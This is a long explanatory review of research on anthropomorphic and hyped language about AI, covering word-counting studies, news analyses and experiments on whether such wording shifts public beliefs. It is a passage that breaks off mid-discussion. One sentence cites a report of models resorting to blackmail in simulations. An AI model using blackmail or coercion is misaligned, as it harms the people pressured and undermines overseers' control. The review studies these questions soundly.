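# How human-like and exaggerated descriptions of AI affect the judgments of the public and regulators

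## What the claim is and what would count as distortion

People often describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems in words normally used for human minds. They say that a chatbot "thinks", "wants" or "lies", or that a game-playing program "decides" on a move. People also make hopeful or alarmed claims about AI that go beyond the evidence. Critics argue that both habits harm the public, because people get a false picture of what AI can do, worry about the wrong dangers, blame the wrong parties and end up with laws that fail to achieve their aims.

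Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that the terms people use for computer systems distort understanding, misdirect public concern and derail law and policy, so effective regulation requires first clearing away the "mythological language". This is among the strongest versions of the claim. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) are less sure that the harm is real. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they tested part of the argument in an experiment because, in their view, it rests on a "largely unexamined assumption" that people see AI differently when a writer describes it in human terms.

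The worry dates back to the first chatbot, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in the mid-1960s. It searched the user's typing for keywords and fitted the user's own words into a stock reply. In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum explained that the program could turn "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH" whatever BLAH meant. Some subjects were still very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and Weizenbaum added that "a certain danger lurks there". In a 1976 book quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he recalled his surprise at how deeply people became involved with the program. But these people were using the program themselves, and they attributed a mind to it without a journalist describing it that way.

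Another computer scientist, Drew McDermott, made the complaint about vocabulary in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), which attacked what he called "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. McDermott was criticizing fellow researchers. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extended the criticism to the public and the press, and to the names of tests. After programs beat human scores on tests such as the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", headlines announced that a Microsoft model had outperformed humans at understanding language.

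### From wording to oversight

Critics argue that descriptions of AI systems affect policy through a series of steps. Readers use a description to form a capability belief, which is a belief about what the system can and cannot do. That belief affects how dangerous they think the system is and who they think should answer for any harm. Those judgments incline them towards some policies and away from others. Officials, who read the same newspapers and depend on these readers' votes, then act.

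In a hypothetical case, a shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund terms, and a newspaper reports that the chatbot "lied". A reader infers that the program knew the right terms and meant to hide them. The reader therefore blames the program more than the shop, fears deceitful machines more than careless shopkeepers, and supports a law against such machines. A legislator drafts one, but nobody tightens the rules on what a shop must check before letting customers use a chatbot.

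Each of these steps is plausible, but any of them can fail. The reader may take "lied" as a figure of speech. A reader who does think the program deceitful may blame the shop even more for using it. The legislator may never hear from the reader, or may trust technical staff over the newspaper. So evidence for one step does not establish the next. A count of human-like verbs in news stories shows that the descriptions exist, but does not measure what readers believe. An experiment that questions people straight after reading can measure belief, blame and policy preference, but not whether the descriptions affect legislation.

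Effects can also weaken at each step. If each of the three steps after capability belief passes on half of the change that reaches it, only an eighth is left by the time officials act. But policy does not always respond in proportion, since a strong effect on one committee chair may change an important law even when a faint effect on millions of readers changes none. Descriptions can also influence officials without first changing public opinion, because officials read company announcements themselves. And agentive wording, which makes the AI system the grammatical doer of an act, might shift blame onto the system without changing anyone's view of what it can do.

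The argument also leaves unclear which way policy will move. Hou and colleagues collect worries from earlier writing. Some writers fear that people who overestimate AI will panic about their jobs, while others fear that they will trust AI too much, so that, for instance, police forces adopt facial recognition too readily. The same mistaken belief could therefore lead people to demand more control or to accept less. A critic who says that human-like language "affects policy" still has to say in which direction, and for whom.

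### Human-like words and exaggerated claims

Anthropomorphic language describes a machine as having human traits such as thinking, wanting, deciding or lying. Hype is a claim about a technology, hopeful or alarming, that is stronger than the evidence available when someone makes it. Either can occur without the other, though people often use the terms together as if they named one fault.

Mitchell gives examples of exaggeration without human-like language and of human-like language without exaggeration. In 2016 *Business Insider* predicted that "10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020". The forecast was wrong, but it did not attribute a mind to the cars. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, said of one match that "AlphaGo thought it would win" only towards the end. The program continually estimates its chance of winning,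 so the remark is accurate if a listener takes "thought" as shorthand for that estimate. Some descriptions are both human-like and exaggerated, as when the *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected its early neural network, the perceptron, to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence".

Hou and colleagues gave one group of participants materials warning that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The warning uses no human-like verb. Whether it is hype depends on how well founded the forecast was when it was made, not on its frightening tone.

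The claim "AI can do paid freelance work" is plainly worded, but it was an exaggeration in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to it by giving AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The best agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, the benchmark table on the AI company Anthropic's page for its newest model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, listed 41.3% for that model, 17.9% for the version before it and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

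The same sentence had become much less of an exaggeration, but it was still imprecise, because "can" doesn't indicate how often an agent succeeds or how much that depends on the version of the model. The best agent fell short on nearly six projects in ten, and someone using the previous version of the same model would have succeeded less than half as often.

So a charge of hype should be judged against the evidence available when the claim was made. A person who made the claim in October 2025 did not have the evidence for it, and later progress does not change that. A debunking from the same month may have been right then and be badly out of date now. The benchmark's name also deserves some of McDermott's suspicion. "Remote Labor Index" sounds like a measure of remote work in general, but the number is a share of one particular collection of freelance projects.

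### Changing the words and changing the facts

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how someone presents a subject. Researchers use the term for two different things, and much of the disagreement over AI language depends on the difference between them.

An equivalence frame changes how facts are expressed without changing the facts. For example, "the agent matched the professional on 41.3% of projects" and "the agent fell short on 58.7% of projects" express the same finding. Druckman (2001) gives the standard example, in which one speaker describes a policy against a disease by how many lives it will save and another by how many people will still die.

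*Equivalence and emphasis frames* describes emphasis frames as focusing on different aspects of an issue rather than presenting logically equivalent information. Druckman gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people may judge differently depending on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or public safety. One news story about AI might dwell on the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, while another dwells on the projects where the best agent still fails. Both stories would be accurate, but their readers would learn different things and so have some reason to form different beliefs.

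Suppose people who read two different texts about AI come to disagree. If only the wording differed, then the wording caused the disagreement, as critics of human-like language allege. If the texts stressed different facts, the readers may simply have learned from what they read, as one would hope. Druckman notes that some scholars take the existence of framing effects as proof that citizens are incompetent, but that conclusion is hard to defend where the content differed. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), reviewing the research on framing through language, call such framing powerful but say its effects are not inevitable, since people can always reframe a subject for themselves. A style guide can fix a wording problem, but a misleading choice of facts has to be corrected with other facts.

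Whether human-like wording changes a claim or only how it is expressed depends partly on the reader. Readers who take "thought" as shorthand will see "AlphaGo thought it would win" and "AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning rose" as two versions of the same fact. Readers who take it literally will see the first as adding a large claim, that the program has thoughts. Mitchell accepts that scientists know the wording is shorthand, but replies that the public and the press may not, and that it can unconsciously shape even experts' ideas.

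It is also difficult to change a text's wording without changing its content. Hou and colleagues edited published articles into pairs, aiming to keep the substance the same. They came fairly close in one pair, where one version says nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other says nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". In the passages on recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy, the human-like version describes the systems as "strongly influencing" people's purchases, while the revision describes companies using the systems to do so. The revision therefore changes the content too, because it tells readers who is acting. The nuclear-weapons warning appeared in a separate set of articles with different content, so any shift it caused would not be evidence against human-like wording.

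### Measuring distortion

A shift in belief is not yet a distortion. Distortion, in the sense that matters here, is a shift away from what the best available evidence supports. To find it one needs three quantities: the reader's belief before reading (*b*₀), the belief afterwards (*b*₁) and the value that the best evidence supports at the time (*e*). The text has distorted the reader's belief if

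|*b*₁ − *e*| > |*b*₀ − *e*|,

or in words, if the reader ends up further from the evidence than where he or she began. If the distance shrinks, the text has informed the reader, however breathless its prose.

Suppose readers estimate the share of Remote Labor Index projects on which the best agent does at least as well as a professional. The beliefs in this table are invented, and the evidence is the October 2025 and November 2026 scores.

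| What happens | Evidence | Before | After | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads "AI can do paid freelance work" in October 2025 | 2.5% | 10% | 40% | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Reads the same sentence in November 2026 | 41.3% | 10% | 40% | 31.3 | 1.3 |
| Reads it in November 2026 and takes it to mean nearly all such work | 41.3% | 10% | 90% | 31.3 | 48.7 |
| Reads in November 2026 that AI "only predicts text" | 41.3% | 40% | 5% | 1.3 | 36.3 |

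The same sentence, changing a reader's mind in the same way, distorts the reader's judgment in October 2025 and corrects it in November 2026. The reader who jumps to 90% moves in the right direction but too far, which also counts as distortion.

The last row covers understatement, a form of distortion that critics of hype tend to overlook. Sinha describes a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, as a "probabilistic text-prediction engine" with no concept of truth. The phrase may be defensible as a description of how the model works. But a reader may well conclude that a text-prediction engine cannot complete a professional's project, and in late 2026 that conclusion is far from what the evidence supports. Such a belief could lead a legislator to leave a real risk alone, just as hype could lead one to pursue an imaginary risk.

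Hype and distortion can also occur separately, because hype is a property of a claim and distortion is an effect on a reader. Someone who discounts every company announcement may read an inflated one without changing their beliefs, and a careless reader can form a false belief from a careful, accurate sentence.

Whether a text distorts people's judgments depends partly on their starting point. If a text raises everyone's estimate by 15 percentage points when the evidence supports 41.3%, people who began at 20% end up closer to the truth, and people who began at 60% end up further from it. The average shift alone therefore can't show whether the text did harm. Many framing studies report only that shift because they were designed to test whether presentation changes people's judgments, not whether it makes them more accurate.

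For some questions there is no single value of *e*. Well-informed people differ widely in their forecasts of what AI will do in twenty years, so we can only ask whether a belief falls outside the range they defend. Blame is even harder to assess. Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself by responsibility when a restaurant chatbot gives the wrong opening hours. No test score can determine the correct ranking. An experiment could show that wording changed the ranking, but calling that change a distortion requires a legal or moral argument that it was in the wrong direction.

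## How common such language is and where it comes from

To measure how common human-like wording about AI is, researchers need a rule for deciding when a sentence treats a machine as a person. The rules now in use give figures ranging from one news sentence in forty to nearly half of all research abstracts on language models, although critics of such wording tend to assume that it is everywhere.

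### Scoring a sentence

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, built their rule on English pronouns. English speakers use "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things, so the words around a gap in a sentence hint at what belongs in the gap. The researchers blank out the name of the system and have RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, estimate how likely each pronoun is in its place. The score is

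*A* = ln(*P*<sub>human</sub> / *P*<sub>non-human</sub>)

where *P*<sub>human</sub> is the combined probability of "he", "she", "him" and "her", and *P*<sub>non-human</sub> that of "it" and "its".

One of their examples is "The machine learning model will start to become aware of the visual world." If RoBERTa, given this sentence with the subject blanked out, gave human pronouns a probability of 0.30 and non-human ones 0.10 (invented figures), the ratio would be 3. The score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.1, so the sentence would count as human-like. For "Engineers trained ____ on a million photographs", the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.40, for a ratio of 0.05 and a score of about −3.0. A score of zero means that the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

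Two of the researchers checked 400 sentences by hand for signs of feeling, thought or human-like action, without seeing the scores. The sentences in which they found such signs were significantly more likely to score above average. In a random sample the average score was −3.28, meaning a non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely as a human one. So the typical sentence about a system treats it as a thing, and the rises described below start from a low base.

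A sentence can also score high while rejecting the idea that AI has a mind. One high-scoring sentence that Cheng and colleagues list comes from a news story whose writer points out that large language models "don't actually think" and sometimes make things up. It scores high because it uses phrasing that normally describes people. A sentence about DeepMind building models able to "mimic a human's" cognition scores low, presumably because it presents the models as something a company makes. A high average is therefore evidence of how writers phrase things, but weak evidence of how many believe that machines have minds.

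### Sorting the wording

Other researchers sort human-like wording by kind. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, wanted to know whether such wording makes people trust a product more (overall, it did not). They divided descriptions of machines into four categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Thinker | The program "knows", "believes" or "decides" |
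| Agent | It "collects", "monitors" or "chooses" |
| Living thing | It has "neurons", "synapses" or a "neural net" |
| Communicator | Users "ask" it things and it "tells" them things |

The categories overlap, as Inie and colleagues say themselves. A program that "decides" is both a thinker and an agent.

AI systems also produce human-like wording themselves, which users read and reporters quote. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines 395 outputs from 50 articles, posts and papers in which someone had described a system as human-like or harmful. It identifies 19 types of expression that might make a reader see a person behind the text.

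| Type of expression | Example from a system's output |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | "I can also think logically, creatively, critically, and empathetically" |
| Self-assessment | "My previous response was an error on my part" |
| Self-awareness and identity | "I think I am human at my core" |
| Self-comparison | "I've never experienced loneliness as a human does" |
| Personality | "I have my own personality" |
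| Perspectives | "I don't think Microsoft has made a mess of Bing" |
| Relationships | "You are one of my favorite users" |
| Reciprocation | "I trust you and I like you too!" |
| Pretense and authenticity | "I am a leading expert in time and clocks" |
| Emotions | "Feeling bored" |
| Intention | "I try to be respectful and polite" |
| Morality | "I have a duty to serve the users of Bing Chat" |
| Conventionality | "I declined to do so, because that's against my rules" |
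| Agreeableness or its opposite | "Why are you so stubborn?" |
| Vulnerability | "Don't use or manipulate me" |
| Right to privacy | "They are asking me to reveal information about myself" |
| Anticipation, recall and change | "I'm always learning and improving" |
| Embodiment | "I sit quietly for a while every day" |
| Deliberate manipulation of language | "Whatcha up to?" |

The collection by DeVrio and colleagues shows the range of such wording but not how common it is, because they picked cases that had already struck somebody as human-like or harmful. Fifteen of the 50 sources concern one product, Microsoft's Bing Chat. The list also includes denials such as "I'm just a language model!", since comparing oneself with others suggests that there is a self to compare. They conclude that simple rules about what a system may say are unlikely to solve the problem.

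### Research papers

Computer scientists were complaining about human-like wording in their own field long before chatbots reached the public. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1985 that such wording was "so pervasive that many of my colleagues don't realize how pernicious it is".

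Cheng and colleagues applied AnthroScore to the abstracts of 601,964 computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023. Average scores rose over the period, and papers about language models scored higher than the rest. Among the ten largest fields, only machine learning came to use more human-like descriptions. The overall rise was partly due to machine-learning papers making up a growing share of the total.

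Ibrahim and Cheng measured the share of abstracts with at least one sentence that scores above zero. Among 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024 that mention a system, network or model, the share rose from 34% to 40% in two years. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In a separate archive of papers on computational linguistics, the field that studies language with computers, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. The gap between 11% and 34% reflects a difference between the archives, not sudden growth.

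Some of this wording is hard to avoid. "Learn" is among the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences, and "machine learning" is the name of the field. McDermott advised calling a program's main loop G0034, but if researchers replaced "machine learning" with a label like that, readers would not know what their papers were about. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that human-like comparisons have been useful, for instance in suggesting that a model might do better if prompted to work through a problem step by step, but they object that researchers rely on them too much.

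### News coverage

News headlines describe AI in more human-like terms than research abstracts do. Cheng and colleagues scored 13,719 headlines and opening lines from news stories that cited papers in their archive, and these scored higher than the abstracts in all ten of the largest fields. Some of the gap reflects a difference in genre, since researchers writing abstracts often say they "propose" or "evaluate" a model, which presents it as an object. But the result held when Cheng and colleagues removed the three most typical verbs at each end of the scale, so genre is probably not the whole explanation. They found no significant rise in the headlines' scores over time.

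*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. It uses 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. A program labelled each of the 49,120 sentences about AI with the kind of situation it described and the part each party played in it. For example, AI is the thinker in "AI thinks" and the speaker in "the AI said".

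Sentences that cast AI as a thinker or speaker rose from 190 in the first half-year to 1,011 in the second, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.22% to 2.33%. Because AI coverage grew more than sixfold, someone who reads general news would have met such sentences far more often, although someone who reads only about AI would have met them a little less often.

Even the fall in share is smaller than it looks. Before the launch, more than a fifth of the human-like sentences followed a single celebrity-news formula, in which an image generator shows what "AI thinks" a star will look like at 60. Excluding sentences that follow this formula, the share falls from roughly 2.5% to roughly 2.2%.

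These percentages depend heavily on who does the counting. When two of the researchers sorted a sample of the sentences by how human-like the wording was, they agreed on only 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. The one with a background in computer science tended to read wording as ordinary technical terms when the social scientist thought it implied a mind. The program also missed pronouns and human names for products, so 2% or 3% is best taken as a minimum.

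Alarm grew more clearly. The share of articles that mentioned a danger, such as a risk, a weapon or a crime, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and words of warning became three times as common relative to other content. In a hand-sorted sample of sentences about danger, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it.

This is not yet evidence of hype, because some of the new stories concerned fraud and cheating at school, which text generators had made easier. However, the share of sentences about danger that mentioned only a broad or unspecified threat roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5% depending on the coder. Such warnings are hard to judge because readers cannot compare a threat with the evidence without knowing what it is.

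In *The Many Morals of AI*, the largest of the recent comparisons, Piper and Pearman (2026) examined whether this alarm is particular to AI. They collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They added 4,000 articles on other subjects from the same organisations. They then used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify each article's tone and its moral, meaning the lesson a reader might draw.

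In North America, 33.1% of articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% elsewhere. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at 40.8%, so the negative coverage of AI there owes a lot to the generally negative tone of the region's newspapers.

Piper and Pearman also found that North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when they adjusted for tone, but the adjusted figure deserves less weight. A cautionary story is negative partly because it is cautionary, so adjusting for tone removes some of the difference being studied. The comparison with non-AI news doesn't have this problem.

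Comparisons with foreign coverage also need care. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found almost no mention of risk. If some foreign outlets leave risks out, North American coverage may seem too cautious only by comparison. Piper and Pearman measure how coverage differs between regions but do not assess which region's coverage best fits the evidence.

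Earlier research shows no simple trend. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of AI coverage in the *New York Times* up to 2016. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes their results as a shift from optimism towards criticism, while Ryazanov and colleagues describe them as growing optimism after 2010. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) may explain the disagreement. It reports that Fast and Horvitz found growing fear of losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare, so reviewers could find support for either description.

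### Company vocabulary and press releases

Much of what journalists write about AI starts with companies. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined 760 articles published over eight months in six UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to an industry product, announcement or initiative, and about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures date from before most people had used a chatbot. Ryazanov and colleagues think that ChatGPT, a commercial product, made the imbalance worse. They found that words for leaders such as chief executives and politicians rose from about 0.6% to 1.1% of the expressions in sentences about AI, though the count doesn't separate company heads from heads of government.

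Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, and his colleagues go further and accuse the industry of choosing its words to mislead. According to the university's *‘Glosslighting’ the public* (2026), they use "glosslighting" to mean manipulating how people understand a technology through the words used to describe it. They argue that "the cloud" hides energy-hungry data centres, and that "hallucination" makes a false answer sound like a person's slip rather than a systematic fault for which the company is responsible. "Superintelligence" and "existential risk" draw attention to the future and away from present harms, and "democratizing AI" suggests that many people share a power that a few companies hold.

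The examples are a good guide to what a term can leave out, but they are weaker evidence of the industry's motives, because the list of "industry terms" includes "data subjects", from European data-protection law, and "existential risk", which philosophers used before AI companies did. Vincent also says that public misunderstanding has worsened, but a list that matches terms with harms cannot establish this, because a trend requires measurements of understanding at more than one date.

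Linguists have a less sinister explanation for why ambiguous terms survive. Making Science Public's *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (2026), a blog post on related research by LaCroix and colleagues, describes earlier work on how people use words with several meanings in ordinary conversation to joke, bond and move smoothly from one speaker to the next. The post also describes a darker side to this ambiguity in AI, where "hallucination" and "introspection" have a narrow technical sense for specialists and a much richer one for everyone else. A company can profit from the richer sense and fall back on the narrow one when challenged, but a term can also mislead in this way without anyone planning it.

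Health research offers the best test of whether journalists pass on exaggerations by companies and laboratories, because a reader can compare three documents: the scientific paper, the university's press release and the news story. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues made this comparison for 462 press releases from 20 British universities and 668 news stories about the same research. They checked whether the press releases and news stories went beyond the papers in giving advice, claiming cause and effect, or drawing conclusions about humans from animal studies.

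| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was already in the press release. But the study was observational, so it doesn't show that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some topics may lead press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently.

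To address that objection, Rachel Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published as *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). Nine press offices supplied 312 press releases, and the researchers assigned some of them to have headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, or an explicit caution about cause and effect. News headlines differed only slightly, with 56% matching the evidence when the release was assigned to the matching treatment and 52% otherwise. This test was weakened because press officers often wrote cautiously in the comparison group too. When releases were grouped by what they actually said, the figures were 60% for those that matched the evidence and 32% for the others, but that comparison is no longer random. Cautious releases did not get less coverage, which weakens the usual excuse for exaggerating.

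The general lesson probably carries over to AI, because hurried reporters rely on the text in front of them whatever the subject, and AI reporters have relied heavily on industry. Companies often launch products without publishing an independent paper, so the announcement is both the advertisement and the main evidence. Journalists then have nothing to check it against, which makes it easier to pass on exaggeration than in health news. The lesson may not extend to human-like wording, because Sumner and Adams traced the strength of claims, and a word like "thinks" may not pass from press release to news story the way a causal claim does. The gap between headlines and abstracts suggests that some human-like wording is added after the abstract is written, but it doesn't show whether press officers or journalists add it.

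### The metaphors people choose for themselves

The public also describes AI in these ways. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked a sample of Americans that matched the national population on age, sex, education and ethnicity to complete the phrase "AI is like". They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and grouped most of them into 20 types. The most common were comparisons to a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Comparisons to a teacher made up 3%, a friend 2%, a god 1% and a thief 0.5%.

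Using AnthroScore, the researchers found that the share of human-like metaphors grew by 34% over the period. They scored an answer such as "a teacher" by using the sentence "AI is a teacher", in which "he" is much more likely than "it" to replace "AI". Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less so. The metaphors also became 41% warmer, but the competence they implied fell by 8%. This fall doesn't fit well with the critics' worry that people who speak of AI as a person will overrate what it can do. However, the competence score measures how close a metaphor's words are to words such as "capable", not what people believe AI can do, so a person who likens AI to a friend may still have an inflated idea of its skill.

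People's age, sex, ethnicity and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in how much they trusted AI. Adding the type of metaphor they chose raised this to about 15%, and adding how human-like, warm and competent the metaphor was raised it to 21%. Warmth and competence mattered more than human-likeness. For example, people who compared AI to a thief, a human metaphor, trusted it less. The relationship between human-like metaphors and trust also differed by sex and age. Women gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, while older people gave more human-like metaphors than younger people and trusted AI more.

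The researchers surveyed different people each month and asked for the metaphor and the trust rating in the same sitting, so it is unclear which influences the other. Calling AI a friend may make someone trust it, or someone who already trusts it may be more likely to call it a friend. Frequent users may also be more likely both to trust AI and to call it a friend.

What people read can change how they write about AI, at least for a short time. Hou and colleagues had participants describe a conversation between a human and a chatbot before and after reading either articles on AI's dangers or other material. Those who read the articles on AI's dangers used more human-like wording the second time. These articles differed from the other material in both content and tone, so it is hard to tell which was responsible. Still, warnings about AI, including those from people who distrust the industry,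 may be one source of human-like language.

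## Does human-like wording change what people believe about AI?

The first step in the critics' argument, that human-like wording changes what people believe about AI, is the easiest to test. Researchers can give similar groups of people two versions of a text, one with human-like wording and one without, and ask both groups the same questions. Several teams have run this experiment or a similar one. In most of these experiments, changing the wording alone made little difference. The clearest effects came from an experiment that also changed the information people were given.

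### Two versions of the same articles

Hou and colleagues ran the most complete test, between January and May 2026. They recruited 900 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants lived in the United States, spoke English as their main language and had no background in computer science. Each person answered a survey, read a seven- or eight-page packet of three articles, and answered a second survey. A short quiz followed each article, and the researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right, which left 815 people.

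Four of the five packets formed two pairs, one about large language models and the other about recommendation systems. The researchers chose explanatory articles that took no side for or against AI, then edited each into a human-like version and a plain version. The human-like version used verbs that people associate with human activity and made the AI system the doer of the action. The plain version used more neutral verbs or presented the system as a tool that people use, so that "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is being used to produce content". One group read that large models "behave in ways that established mathematical theories say they shouldn't", while the other read that the models "exhibit patterns that challenge established mathematical theories".

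The fifth packet contained three unedited warnings about AI: a Center for AI Safety (a research and advocacy group) paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. It tested whether one sitting of reading could change anyone's survey answers. Without that test, a finding of no effect might only mean that the surveys were not sensitive enough to detect one.

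The surveys covered five subjects: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people may lose control of AI, whether AI will replace human workers such as doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues drew 13 measures from the answers. For each measure they calculated how much the average answer changed in each group, and took the difference between those changes as the effect of the wording:

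effect = (after − before)<sub>human-like</sub> − (after − before)<sub>plain</sub>

Subtracting the starting point matters because the groups started with different averages. On the five-point question about AI's effect on society, readers of the human-like packet on language models started at 2.20 and readers of the plain packet at 1.84. Both averages rose by 0.13, so the estimated effect of the wording was about zero. Comparing only the final answers would have shown a gap of 0.36, which might have been mistaken for an effect of the wording.

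### What a Bayes factor measures

An ordinary significance test is poorly suited to showing that something has no effect. If the test finds nothing, the reason may be that there is nothing to find or that too few people took part. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data:

BF<sub>01</sub> = *P*(data | no effect) / *P*(data | some effect)

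A BF<sub>01</sub> of 6 means the data are six times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it makes some difference. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the odds at six to one in favour of no effect, a probability of about 86%. A value below 1 is evidence for an effect, and researchers often report the reciprocal, BF<sub>10</sub>. Hou and colleagues treated values between one third and 3 as inconclusive, a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong evidence.

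The hypothesis of "some effect" is too vague to predict anything until the researchers say how large an effect they have in mind. They assumed a bell curve of possible effects centred on zero, with a spread (*τ*) of one eighth of the answer scale. On a question with answers from 0 to 4, that is half a point. When two groups change by almost the same amount, the calculation becomes simple:

BF<sub>01</sub> ≈ √(1 + *τ*²/*s*²)

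where *s* is the standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from the chance of who happened to take part. For the language-model packets and the question about society, the reported BF<sub>01</sub> is 6.64. With *τ* at 0.5, that implies a standard error of about 0.076 points, so the true effect of the wording probably lies within 0.15 points of zero. That is less than 4% of the width of the scale. The warning packet lowered the average answer to the same question by 0.40 points.

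### Little effect from the wording, more from the warnings

When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The evidence was inconclusive on the thirteenth, whether AI will be as good as human teachers within 10 to 20 years. Among people who read about language models, the share expecting AI to match teachers rose from 30% to 34% after the human-like packet and fell by about one percentage point after the plain one. That could be a real effect, but with 13 measures and two technologies, one result of this size is likely to occur by chance.

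The evidence is weaker for each technology on its own. Seven of the 13 measures favoured no effect for language models and ten did for recommendation systems, and nearly all the rest were inconclusive. The results also depend on how large an effect one expects. When the researchers halved *τ*, so that "some effect" meant a smaller one, only two measures for language models and three for recommendation systems still passed the threshold for favouring no effect. A very small effect predicts almost the same data as no effect, and groups of fewer than 200 people are too small to distinguish the two. The experiment therefore gives good evidence against a moderate effect but much weaker evidence against a slight one.

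After reading the warnings, people thought worse of AI's effect on society (BF<sub>10</sub> ≈ 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (BF<sub>10</sub> ≈ 37). On the other 11 measures, the evidence favoured no change for three and was inconclusive for eight. Even frank warnings changed only some beliefs, so it is less surprising when milder changes to a text seem to have no effect.

These figures come from a cruder comparison than the one for wording, because the researchers compared the warned group only with its own earlier answers. On some subjects, they also asked different questions in the second survey. Agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell in all five groups, including the one that had just read the warnings, probably because the second set of statements was more extreme. It is easier to agree that AI can influence people's opinions than that humans may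 one day be unable to switch it off. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among people who read the warnings and by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other groups, so the warnings may have raised this worry even though the before-and-after comparison did not show it.

The idea that alarming articles lead people to describe a chatbot conversation in more human-like terms is still a guess. Hou and colleagues call their evidence for it strong, but the Bayes factor is 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own thresholds. The evidence is much better that articles describing language models in human-like terms do not have this effect (BF<sub>01</sub> = 18).

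Uneven exclusions may have biased the comparison. Each group started with 200 people, but the analysis left out 25 who read the human-like packet on language models and 38 who read the plain one. The gap could be chance. But if the plain text was harder to follow, the quiz removed more weak readers from that group, and the two groups then differed in reading ability as well as in what they had read.

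### Trust in imaginary products

Inie and colleagues measured trust rather than general opinions about AI. They invented 16 products, such as a legal adviser and an email assistant, and arranged them in eight pairs. Each of the 954 participants read two pitches of fewer than 80 words, one for each product in a pair. The researchers randomly chose which product was described in human-like wording and which in plain wording. Participants then said which product they would trust more for themselves, which would give its users better results, or both.

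One experiment found no clear evidence that human-like wording makes people trust a product more. People picked the product described in human-like terms in 51.0% of 4,985 choices about their own use and in 50.9% of 4,968 choices about users in general. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split, and with so many choices, a preference much stronger than 52% or 53% would be hard to reconcile with the data. What the product did mattered far more than how it was described. In the first round, 258 of 320 people preferred a shopping assistant called Shoppr to its rival, and of those 258, 133 had read the human-like pitch for it and 125 the plain one.

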